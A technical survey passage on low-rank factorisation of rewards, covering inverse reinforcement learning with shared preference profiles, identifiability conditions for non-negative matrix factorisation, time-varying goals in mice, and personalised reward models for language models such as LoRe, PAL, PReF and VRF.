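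This version assumes that the designers know the factors and that people differ only in their weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise starts with experts who share features but have private weight vectors. If the factors are unknown, the analyst has to learn reward functions as well. The table then has one column for each combination of state and action, and it splits into the people's weights and K basis rewards. The algebra is the same, but the results are harder to interpret. A profile lists weights on named factors, whereas a basis reward is a map of values, and someone has to guess what it stands for from where it is high and low.

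Sharing profiles across people can determine weights that one person's data leave ambiguous. Trips on routes A, B and C give two equations for three scaled weights, which left a half-line of possible weights for the robot's user. Suppose other people's data have already established two profiles, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which puts most weight on progress, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which puts most weight on saving energy. A new user's scaled weights are then a₁ times the first profile plus a₂ times the second, and two equations are enough to find a₁ and a₂.

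This works only for people whose weights are a mixture of the profiles. No mixture of these two profiles matches the user with true weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), because every mixture puts a tenth of the weight on clearance. A non-negative fit to that user's trips, most of which take route B, returns a₁ = a₂ = 0, as if the user chose at random. The designers would need a third profile with more weight on clearance.

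### The matrix between the two tables

For any invertible K×K matrix M,

AP = (AM⁻¹)(MP).

The new tables give every person the same weights as the old ones. This ambiguity adds to the limits on what can be inferred from behaviour about one person's weights, and it remains even if the designers know all of W without error. Since M has K² entries, 16 of the 4,200 parameters in the large example are redundant.

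Suppose three people mix the two profiles in proportions of 70/30, 50/50 and 30/70. Their weights are (0.59, 0.1, 0.31), (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and (0.31, 0.1, 0.59). An analyst could describe these weights equally well as a shared pattern, (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), plus 0.4, 0 and −0.4 times a second pattern, (0.35, 0, −0.35). Readers might take the first description to mean two types of people and the second to mean one type with a single axis of disagreement, but no amount of data about these three people can favour either description.

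### What non-negativity restores

The second description uses negative numbers, so it is ruled out if we require both tables to be non-negative, with the profiles on the simplex and each person's shares summing to one. All three people's weights lie on the line (x, 0.1, 0.9 − x), so both profiles must lie on it too, with every person's weights between them. The first profile can therefore be anywhere from (0.59, 0.1, 0.31), where it equals the first person's weights, to (0.9, 0.1, 0), where its weight on energy reaches zero. The second can be anywhere from (0.31, 0.1, 0.59) to (0, 0.1, 0.9).

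| Choice | First profile | Second profile | Shares of the first profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | (0.59, 0.1, 0.31) | (0.31, 0.1, 0.59) | 100%, 50%, 0% |
| True | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 70%, 50%, 30% |
| Widest | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 66%, 50%, 34% |

Non-negativity reduces an unlimited set of matrices to two intervals, but both are wide. The first person's share of the first profile could be anything from 47% to 100%.

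The choice of profiles doesn't change the rewards of the three people already in the table, but it matters for newcomers. Suppose a fourth person has the first true profile, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and a choice sharpness of β = 10. This person prefers route A to route C 87% of the time. The closest weights that a model with the tightest profiles can represent are (0.59, 0.1, 0.31), which predict 70%. The widest profiles can represent the newcomer exactly, so they are safer for prediction. However, they rule out fewer weights, so they help less when there is little data on a newcomer.

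Non-negativity can also raise the number of profiles needed. Suppose there are four factors and four people, and each person splits their weight equally between a different pair made up of one of the first two factors and one of the last two. Their table has rank 3, because two of the people's weights, added factor by factor, equal the sum of the other two's. But three non-negative profiles can't reproduce the table. The four people sit at the corners of a square, which is also the whole non-negative region in their plane. Three profiles would form a triangle inside that square, and such a triangle can't contain all four corners.

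### When the profiles are unique

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, asked when a non-negative factorisation has only one solution. Their patterns were parts of images, but the geometry is the same here. All non-negative combinations of K patterns form a cone, which must contain the data and stay inside the non-negative region. The factorisation is unique if only one such cone exists. They argue that if every entry of the data is strictly positive, the data lie well inside the region and many cones fit around them. All the weights in the robot example are at least 0.1, which is why their factorisation is not unique.

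*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) includes a proof that shows how the ambiguity arises. If the first profile has some weight on every factor that the second uses, an analyst can subtract a little of the second profile from the first and give each person slightly more of the second to compensate. In the robot example, subtracting an eighth of the second profile from the first leaves (0.7875, 0.0875, 0), which rescales to (0.9, 0.1, 0), the far end of the interval. For the factorisation to be unique, then, each profile in any pair must leave out some factor that the other uses. Someone must also have the first profile in the pair without the second, and someone else the second without the first.

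With two profiles, these conditions are also sufficient. The robot's profiles would be unique only if they were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) and, for each profile, at least one person held that profile alone.

With more profiles, the conditions are no longer sufficient. An older result guarantees a unique factorisation if both tables are separable, meaning that every profile has at least one person who holds no other profile and at least one factor that no other profile uses. Few real data sets meet this requirement. According to *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), Huang and others relaxed it considerably with a condition they called "sufficiently scattered".

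Three pure profiles can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, with each person placed in it according to their shares. Separability requires a person at every corner. The sufficiently scattered condition requires only that the shape spanned by the people contain the circle that touches all three sides, and that a technical condition rule out borderline cases. Six people who mix two profiles 80/20, one for each ordered pair, meet this condition, although none holds a pure profile. At 60/40 they don't, because the shape cuts across the circle near the corners. If the people's table and the profiles' table both meet the condition, the factorisation is unique. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, as Gillis and Rajkó note, so for a large K an analyst may have to assume it holds.

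Donoho and Stodden tested their conditions on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. The factorisation separated all 16 combinations of limb and position. But every drawing contained the same torso, which violated the conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the recovered parts. A preference that everyone shares could spread across several profiles in the same way.

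### Choosing the tightest profiles

When several factorisations fit, a common rule is to choose the profiles that enclose the smallest volume, or the shortest segment if there are two profiles. If every mixture of the profiles is equally common in the population, this rule maximises the likelihood, because the probability density of each person's weights is one divided by the volume that contains everyone's weights.

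For the three robot users, the rule picks (0.59, 0.1, 0.31) and (0.31, 0.1, 0.59), which are the weights of the first and third person. Observing more people helps only if some of them have more extreme shares. If shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the largest share of the first profile averages 75% among three people and 99.9% among a thousand, and the tightest profiles approach the true ones. If nobody in the population has more than a 70% share of either profile, the rule picks the wrong profiles however many people the designers observe.

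Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) give the exact requirement in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. Without noise, the tightest profiles are the true ones if the profiles are linearly independent and the people's shares are sufficiently scattered. The profiles need no zeros. With two profiles, "sufficiently scattered" means the same as separable, so each profile needs a pure holder, but with three or more the 80/20 people are enough. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) reaches the same solution by spreading the people's shares as widely as possible, and has the same guarantee when there is no noise.

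Weights estimated from behaviour always contain noise. However small the noise is, some tables that meet the scattered condition have tightest profiles far from the true ones. Barbarino and colleagues prove that recovery is stable if the people cover the part of a larger circle that lies inside the triangle. Their bound on the recovery error then grows with the square root of the noise. If every profile has a pure holder, the bound grows in proportion to the noise, which is better when the noise is small. Both bounds get worse when the profiles resemble each other.

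### Several experts with unknown rewards

Kishikawa and Arai (2021) brought this kind of factorisation into IRL in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*. The following year, *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticised earlier methods for either assuming that each objective's reward is known or ignoring the constraints on the weights. Its method estimates the rewards and weights together while enforcing those constraints, and it gave better estimates than the earlier methods on basic benchmark problems.

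If the table holds rewards instead of weights, shaping becomes a problem again, because each expert's estimated reward may contain a different shaping term. Two experts with identical rewards can then have different rows, so a table of true rank 1 can appear to have rank 2.

Adding a positive constant such as 0.1 to every reward in a task of fixed length doesn't change behaviour, but it makes every entry of a non-negative table strictly positive, which removes the zeros that a unique factorisation depends on. A zero weight on a known factor means that the person doesn't care about it, but zero is only a convention for a learned reward, so a guarantee that relies on it is less useful.

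*Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MOIQ, a method that infers a vector of rewards for each expert, with one component per objective, and penalises differences between the experts' vectors. The experts should then differ only in their weights, so the learned reward can be used for preferences that none of them had. Some demonstrations are labelled with the expert's preferences, and a separate network predicts the missing labels. MOIQ comes close to expert performance with full labels and remains competitive when labels are few or noisy.

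The labels also help with the ambiguity. If the designers know table A and its columns are linearly independent, the identity is the only matrix M that leaves A unchanged. Asking a few people to state their priorities may therefore help determine the basis rewards more than recording many more trips would.

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts from only two sets of demonstrations, each from an expert who strongly favours one objective, and aims to produce good policies for all the preferences in between. It learns new reward functions at chosen distances from the two it already has, trains a policy on each, and repeats the process from there. Blending the two data sets in various proportions would be simpler, but the resulting policies tend towards an average of the experts' actions and are often dominated.

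In a simulated car task, the resulting set of policies scored 5.89 on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes the policies dominate. The best competing method scored 5.01, and policies trained on the true rewards scored 6.06. In the terms used above, the two experts are the profiles, as under the tightest rule. The assumption that each favours a different objective serves the same purpose as pure holders in the theory.

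### One animal over time

The rows of the table can also be moments instead of people. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, use this form to study mice whose goals change as they get tired or have had enough to drink. The reward for being in state s at time t is

r_t(s) = α₁,ₜu₁(s) + … + α_K,ₜu_K(s).

Each u_k is a "goal map" that assigns a value to every state, and the weights α vary over time. With |S| states and T time steps, an unrestricted reward has |S| × T values, while the factorised reward has (|S| + T)K. For a grid of 25 cells, 50 steps and two maps, that is 150 values instead of 1,250.

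Ashwood and colleagues assume that the weights follow a random walk, so large jumps between consecutive steps are unlikely. The choice probabilities come from the maximum causal entropy equations. To fit the model, they alternate between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. They choose the number of maps by testing the model on held-out trajectories.

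They applied the method to recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten thirsty mice had access to a water port, and ten others that were not thirsty had no port. Two maps were enough for each group. For the thirsty mice, one map had a high value at the water port and the other at the entrance to their home cage. The water port was worth more at the start of a trip, and home was worth more after about six seconds. The other group had a home map and an "explore" map, which had positive values at many places in the maze and a very low value at home. For both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than methods with a fixed reward.

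These results describe selected trips. Each mouse made more than 100, but behaviour varied so much between animals and over the night that the researchers used a clustering algorithm to pick about 200 similar trips per group. They also say the method needs over a hundred trajectories to work.

The maps are less certain than the rewards. Ashwood and colleagues point out that the data can't determine a constant added to the rewards or the relative scale of maps and weights. Their priors also can't distinguish between rotated versions of the solution, because they give all the weights the same variance and penalize the sum of the squared map values, and neither changes when the maps and weights are rotated together. A "water" map and a "home" map therefore fit exactly as well as a "water plus home" map and a "water minus home" map, and which pair comes out depends partly on the random starting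 values. The finding that the water port loses value during a trip while home gains it is sounder because it doesn't depend on the rotation.

Other models replace gradual change with switching. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as jumping between separate reward functions, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also allows rewards and choices to depend on what the animal did before. Under pure switching, only one reward function is active at any moment, so each row of the weight table has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every moment is then a pure holder, and only the order of the reward functions remains ambiguous in the factorisation. However, a pure switching model can't represent a mouse that is somewhat thirsty and somewhat tired at once.

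*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) keeps continuous weights. It first learns reusable patterns of behaviour, then works out time-varying reward weights from them. The second step requires the value function, which is practical to compute only with finitely many states and actions. The paper therefore checks the recovered rewards only in its discrete experiments.

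### Searching for the lowest rank

All these methods for rewards that change over time require the analyst to specify the number of patterns or try several. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, instead uses an optimizer to find a low rank. The method starts from the exact policy. As with a fixed reward, each choice of value function gives a reward that explains the policy, but here every step has its own function v_t. The rewards depend linearly on these functions. The method arranges the rewards for the T steps as the columns of a matrix and looks for the v_t that give it the lowest rank, which means the fewest basis rewards.

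Minimizing rank directly is hard, because rank jumps from one whole number to the next. A table's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. These values are never negative, and they measure the table's extent in independent directions. Shehab and colleagues minimize the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm. For the three robot users' weights, the singular values are about 1.12, 0.28 and 0. A small error in the weights would raise the rank from 2 to 3 but would barely change the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is also convex, and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver can find the global minimum. That minimum doesn't always have the lowest possible rank, but minimizing the nuclear norm instead of the rank was accurate enough in the experiments.

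The test used a five-by-five grid with one cell for home and one for water. The weights on these cells followed a random walk over 50 steps. Because the reward also depends on the action, an unrestricted reward has 6,250 values, compared with 350 for a reward of rank 2. To see whether the recovered reward was useful elsewhere, the researchers computed the best policies for it in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. They measured how well each policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

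| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| From the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| From the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| From Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| From a fixed reward (maximum entropy) | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The size of these log-likelihoods suggests that they are averages per decision. If so, choosing uniformly at random among the five actions would score −1.61. In the grid with barriers, the low-rank reward scored very close to the true one, while the other two learned rewards did worse than keeping the policy from the original grid.

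The comparison with Ashwood and colleagues' method is uneven. That method scales poorly with the amount of data, so Shehab and colleagues gave it far fewer demonstrations than their own method used when learning from demonstrations. It still received five times as many trajectories as its developers had reported using. For the transfer test, Shehab and colleagues gave their own method the exact policy. Other conditions favoured the competing methods, since the weights followed the random walk that Ashwood and colleagues' method assumes, and the fixed-reward method received the true factors.

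Demonstrations give only estimates of the policy's choice probabilities, and even small errors in these estimates destroy the low-rank structure. The method therefore accepts any reward consistent with a range of probabilities around the estimates. The paper measures the effect of sample size only for its other method, which looks for the fewest changes in the reward over time. In the same small grid, with rewards that changed five times, that method needed eight million trajectories to find all five changes every time, and found only about one with 200,000.

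Minimizing the rank does not remove the ambiguity represented by the matrix M. The solution gives the space that the basis rewards span, and any linearly independent vectors that span this space can serve as its basis. Shehab and colleagues therefore projected their basis onto the true factors and standardized the weights before comparing the recovered factors with the true ones. The close match in their plots shows that the home and water maps lie in or near the recovered space, but not that the method would have identified those maps without this alignment. An analyst who studies a real animal or a robot's user has no true factors to align with.

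The method also allows weights of either sign. An analyst who wants non-negative weights on readable basis rewards could factor the recovered table again under that constraint, but whether the answer is unique would depend on some moments being close to pure and on where the analyst sets the zero of the reward.

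## Low-rank weights fitted to many people's comparisons

Developers of language models collect many comparisons, but usually only a few from each person. The standard method pools them and fits a single reward, which averages out disagreement. If half the people prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the pooled reward gives length no weight and suits neither group. A low-rank model learns a few basis rewards from everyone's comparisons and uses each person's own comparisons only to find that person's weights on them.

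### A few numbers per person

A reward model for text usually starts with a trained language model, which converts a prompt x and a response y into an embedding e(x, y), a list of several thousand numbers. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the reward of user u as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀV w_u.

The table V has one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each of K basis rewards, and w_u lists the user's K weights. If the embedding held the delivery robot's three factor totals, each column of V would be a profile over progress, clearance and energy saved, but the numbers in a real embedding have no such names.

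When a user prefers response y⁺ to y⁻, let Δ = e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻). The Bradley–Terry model gives this preference the probability σ(ΔᵀVw_u), and training chooses V and all the users' weights to maximize the sum of the log probabilities. With V fixed, finding each user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. Fitting both at once is harder because V and w_u multiply each other. For example, if the weights can be negative, reversing every sign in both V and the weights leaves the predictions unchanged, but halfway between these two solutions every entry is zero and the model gives every preference a probability of 1/2.

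With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and eight basis rewards, each new user adds eight weights to fit instead of 4,096.

### Mixtures on the simplex

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) keeps each user's weights on the simplex with a softmax. It takes embeddings from an existing reward model, which it leaves unchanged, and fits V and the weights together. To add a new user, it holds V fixed and fits only that user's weights to the few answers available.

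Because the weights sum to one, the model has no separate parameter for how consistently each person chooses. Suppose two people have the same tastes, but one answers more consistently. Their reward vectors point in the same direction, but the more consistent person's is longer, and weights that sum to one can represent both only if the basis rewards allow for both lengths. Some basis rewards may therefore describe how consistently people answer instead of what they like. This has little effect on accuracy, which measures only how often the preferred response gets the higher reward.

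Bose and colleagues report that LoRe beat a single shared reward on three data sets. The first, PersonalLLM, simulates each user by mixing the scores of ten reward models in random proportions. These proportions are non-negative and sum to one, so the data have exactly the form that LoRe assumes. The second contains real workers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The third, PRISM, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their conversations with language models. The largest gain was on PRISM, where LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy for new users with about four comparisons each, compared with 61.0% for the shared reward.

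Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, also use weights on the simplex, but each user mixes K prototypes. In one version, a prototype is an ideal point, and a response scores higher the closer it is to the user's own mixture of these points. If a linear map A converts embeddings into the space where the model measures distance, and P holds the prototypes, the reward is

−‖A(x − Pw)‖² = −xᵀMx + 2xᵀMPw − wᵀPᵀMPw, with M = AᵀA,

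where x is now the embedding of a prompt and response together. The last term is the same for both responses and cancels in a comparison. What remains is a reward that everyone shares plus a weighted sum of K basis rewards. In PAL's second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and the reward is directly a weighted sum of K basis rewards.

Adding a new user again means fitting K weights with everything else fixed. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with K instead of the embedding length D if the training data includes on the order of D² people. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that is about 17 million people. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not cover studies with hundreds or thousands of users.

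Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Reddit summaries with labels that depended only on length. A majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Using two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices. An earlier personalized method predicted only 55%, although it did almost as well as PAL on users it had trained on. This shows that PAL can quickly sort people into two opposed groups, but not that real readers form such groups. On a large set of real choices between images, PAL beat earlier reward models with just one prototype. The researchers suspect that the strict instructions given to annotators had removed much of the disagreement. When they tinted some of the images and simulated one group that liked red and another that liked blue, PAL scored 95.2% and a shared reward scored 75.4%.

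Like the delivery robot's two profiles, PAL's prototypes can't represent someone whose tastes lie outside all of their possible mixtures.

### Signed weights and chosen questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows negative weights. Its method, PReF, only discourages large weights, by penalizing the sum of their squares. PReF first arranges users' choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. It gets starting values from a singular value decomposition of this table, then refines them by maximum likelihood. Without this start or the penalty, results varied much more between training runs.

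The table is useful only if different people judge the same pairs, and PRISM's participants did not. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants and add answers until each prompt had 50. Their results on this expanded version of PRISM are partly about simulated people.

For a new user, PReF chooses questions about whatever the weights leave most uncertain. Let φ be the difference between two responses on the K basis rewards. The method looks for a pair with a high value of

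φᵀH⁻¹φ, where H = Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the questions already answered, p is the predicted probability of each answer, λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there are two basis rewards, λ is 1, and the user has answered four questions in which the responses differed by one unit on the first basis reward alone. If each p was about 0.5, another such question scores about 0.5. A question whose responses differ by one unit on the second basis reward alone scores 1, so it is the better choice. PReF then generates a pair of responses that differ in roughly the chosen way. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues say a new user needs to answer 10 to 20.

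In one test, language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short responses or for long ones. A language model judged personalized responses better than unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after five answers from the user and 85% after 20. The traits came in opposite pairs, so this population suited signed weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 questions, and PReF used the answers to estimate their weights on basis rewards learned from the simulated users. In 15 further comparisons, volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. They never compared it with a response tailored to somebody else, so it's unclear whether they preferred it because it fit them personally or because it had changes that most people would have liked.

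### Directions from principal component analysis

Basis rewards can also come from comparisons that don't record who gave each answer. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, compute the embedding difference Δ for 550,000 comparisons and find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. They use each direction as a basis reward and call the resulting models Decomposed Reward Models.

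Requiring the directions to be perpendicular settles most of the ambiguity about which basis to use, but people's concerns need not be perpendicular. The analysis also ranks directions by how much the responses differ along them, whether or not people disagree about those differences. It leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so a direction that measures humour could equally measure its absence. Luo and colleagues point out that both signs need to be considered.

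Their rule for a new user nevertheless gives every direction a positive weight:

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

where L_i is the average logistic loss on the user's answers when direction i is the whole reward. A direction that points the wrong way gets a small weight instead of a negative one, and the model can use it in reverse only if the reversed version is also in the list. The weights also change little as evidence accumulates, because L_i is an average. A direction with a loss of 0.30 gets about 1.5 times the weight of a useless one with a loss of 0.69, whether the user has answered five questions or 5,000.

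The "users" in the experiments were categories of test question, such as humour or scientific rigour. With five examples per category and 100 directions, average accuracy for a small reward model rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions gave 84.8%, so about 70% of the gain came from having many directions to weight. For a larger model, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.1%, and the better of two kinds of random direction gave 87.5%.

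### Uncertainty about a user's weights

Three answers say much less about a person than 300, but LoRe and PReF return a single list of weights in both cases. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent a user by a normal distribution in a 64-dimensional space. Their method, variational reward factorization (VRF), finds a new user's weights in four steps:

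1. A trained network converts each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution with its own mean and spread.
2. The method multiplies these distributions together, so precise ones count for more and the combined spread shrinks as answers accumulate.
3. It measures how far the result lies from a similar distribution for each basis reward, adding the squared differences in means and in spreads.
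4. A softmax gives the nearest basis rewards the largest weights, which lie on the simplex.

This takes 0.6 milliseconds once the embeddings are ready, while methods that fit the weights by gradient steps take 83 to 114 milliseconds. The user's uncertainty has a limited effect on the weights, though. If all the basis rewards had the same spread, an uncertain user would be further from each of them by the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the added distance.

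The training loss also makes predictions less confident when the basis rewards disagree. If m is the weighted average of their reward differences for a pair and v is the weighted variance, the probability becomes

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

Suppose a user puts equal weight on two basis rewards, which favour the first response by 3 and −1. Then m is 1 and v is 4, so the correction lowers the probability that the user prefers the first response from 73% to 65%. The variance v measures disagreement between basis rewards, so a user known to have evenly mixed tastes gets the same correction as one we know little about.

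On PRISM, VRF's accuracy averaged 61.8% over known and new users, compared with 60.1% for a shared reward. VRF's probabilities were also more accurate, with the average gap between predicted and observed rates falling from 0.084 to 0.027. When Lee and colleagues replaced the new loss with the ordinary one, accuracy dropped to 58.2%, below that of the shared reward.

### Signed against non-negative weights

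Non-negative weights work poorly when people want opposite things. Suppose the delivery robot has one basis reward, progress, and that some users like fast robots and others slow ones. Route A's progress is 0.3 higher than C's. A user with a weight of +10 prefers A 95% of the time, and a user with a weight of −10 prefers it 5% of the time. On the simplex, a single weight must equal one, so all users have the same reward. If the two groups are equal in size, the best fit is a reward of zero, which predicts 50% for everyone.

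Eldagla and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated users, who had positive weights on some traits and negative weights on others. They all judged pairs from the same 1,200 responses, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of the pairs. With one basis reward, LoRe's non-negative weights scored 0.509, about the same as guessing, while signed weights scored 0.890. With two basis rewards, non-negative weights reached 0.888 because one basis reward could be roughly the reverse of the other, which fixes the problem in the same way as adding a negated factor.

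K signed weights can always be replaced by K + 1 non-negative ones, so the number of basis rewards doesn't generally have to double. The extra basis reward is minus the sum of the others. For example, 2v₁ − v₂ equals 3v₁ plus one unit of −(v₁ + v₂). Requiring non-negative weights is therefore most restrictive when K is very small. The simulated population was also a hard case for non-negative weights, since the score of 0.890 for one signed basis reward means that most of the disagreement ran along a single line.

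When weights can be negative, the individual basis rewards aren't identifiable, because multiplying V by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves each user's complete reward direction, Vw_u, unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only Vw_u. Restricting the weights to the simplex reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it, as in the example of the delivery robot's two profiles.

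### Removing the personal part of the weights

The main purpose of Reward Basis Decomposition is to separate what people share from what is personal. It writes each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the user's departure from it. Training minimizes

−average log σ(ΔᵀV(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × average ‖Vδ_u‖².

The last two terms are penalties that determine how the weights are divided between w̄ and the personal δ_u. Without them, an analyst could add any vector to w̄ and subtract it from every δ_u, leaving each sum w̄ + δ_u unchanged. After training, setting every δ_u to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

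Eldagla and colleagues applied this to 200 English-speaking users of Community Alignment, a data set with 15,000 participants from five countries. The typical user had provided 225 comparisons, far more than in PRISM. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019. The terms also did not improve accuracy for users with at least 200 or at least 250 comparisons. Changing λ_δ, even to zero, made no detectable difference. At zero, however, the penalties no longer favour putting shared preferences in w̄, so that check depends partly on where training stopped.

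They also fitted V and w̄ to 140 users and then added 60 new ones. Fitting personal weights never did better than giving each new user the shared weights:

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared weights | Personal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 ± 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 ± 0.003 |

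The base reward model scored 0.638 on the new users before any fitting to these data. The shared direction therefore improved predictions for people it had not been fitted to.

The average gain could be near zero even if personal weights helped a small group with unusual tastes. If they raised accuracy by ten points for 3% of users and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, which this experiment would barely detect.

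In the main comparison on Community Alignment, the new method scored 0.030 above the base model, and LoRe scored 0.032 below it. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to regularization, the penalties that stop a model from memorizing its training data. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, while the new method predicted 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of new ones. More than half of the gap in scores was present with one basis reward, when LoRe gives every user the same reward.

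The gap is weak evidence about the effect of signed weights. The researchers tuned the new method's penalties but ran LoRe without its optional regularisation towards the base model's direction. They call this the setting most favourable to LoRe, but strong regularisation should have brought LoRe close to the base model, which did better on these data. They also didn't test non-negative weights with the new penalties.

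### What the shared direction measures

Fitting the shared direction to different users changes its weights much more than its predictions. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and they were almost equally accurate. Many changes to a direction in 4,096 dimensions have little effect on the scores of real text. Nearly flat directions like these also make a single person's weights hard to determine.

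This makes the direction hard to interpret. The researchers compared it with directions for 11 concepts. They obtained these by asking a language model to write pairs of responses that differed in a concept such as confidence or fluency. The similarities were above chance for seven concepts, but none exceeded 0.08. When a second language model wrote the pairs from the same instructions, some concept directions changed considerably, and the one for repetition pointed partly the opposite way. A label such as "confidence" may therefore depend on which model wrote the examples.

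### Planted preferences

If a method finds no personal preferences, either the data contain none or the method can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked the second possibility by planting known preferences in simulated users. A single direction fitted to all these users scored 0.522, while a user's own direction scored 0.911. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 0.40. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this advantage was about zero.

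A second check used the real response pairs in PRISM, but removed any existing preference along one direction and added a new one with opposite signs for two groups of users. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the added preference to 0.83 with it. Having little data per person therefore doesn't by itself prevent the method from finding a strong preference.

But the planted preference was very strong. Even the weakest one tested was half as long as the typical difference between two embeddings. If those differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of their length would lie along any one direction, so the planted signal would be about 30 times as large. It also split people into two opposed groups, the easiest pattern for one signed weight to capture. The method could miss preferences that are milder or depend on the topic. Even among the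 simulated users, it matched only about half more closely to their own planted direction than to anyone else's.

### The formatting bug in LoRe's code

While preparing their comparison with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's published code. It stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. The preferred response could therefore be identified from punctuation alone, in both the training and test data. Correcting the format lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, the same as the base model's.

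Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates this bug affected the accuracies published in Bose and colleagues' April 2025 paper. The size of the effect is unclear. The drop to 0.59 apparently refers to PRISM, where the base model scores 0.590, but LoRe's published accuracy there is 71%, not 98%. The bug as described therefore doesn't reproduce the published number, and Eldagla and colleagues don't say whether it affected the other two data sets.

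Lee and colleagues tested LoRe independently with a different language model. On PRISM, LoRe scored 60.0% on average over known and new users, and the shared reward scored 60.1%.

### Gains by data set and baseline

The table shows percentage accuracy for new users. The PersonalLLM rows use the most diverse simulated users, and the Reddit rows use 150 training comparisons from each known worker. The last column gives PAL's result in the first study, VRF's in the second and Reward Basis Decomposition's in the third.

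| Data | Study | Comparisons per new user | Shared reward | LoRe | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 | 86.5 |
| PersonalLLM | Lee and colleagues | 9 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Reddit | Bose and colleagues | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| Reddit | Lee and colleagues | 50 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 59.0 |
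| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | about 10 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Community Alignment | Eldagla and colleagues | 50 | 66.6 | – | 66.1 |

Personal weights help most where researchers built the disagreement into the data, as in PersonalLLM and in PAL's tests with summary length and image colours. Even there, a method can overfit. In Lee and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4% on known users with 45 comparisons each but 81.1% on new users with nine each, well below the shared reward's score.

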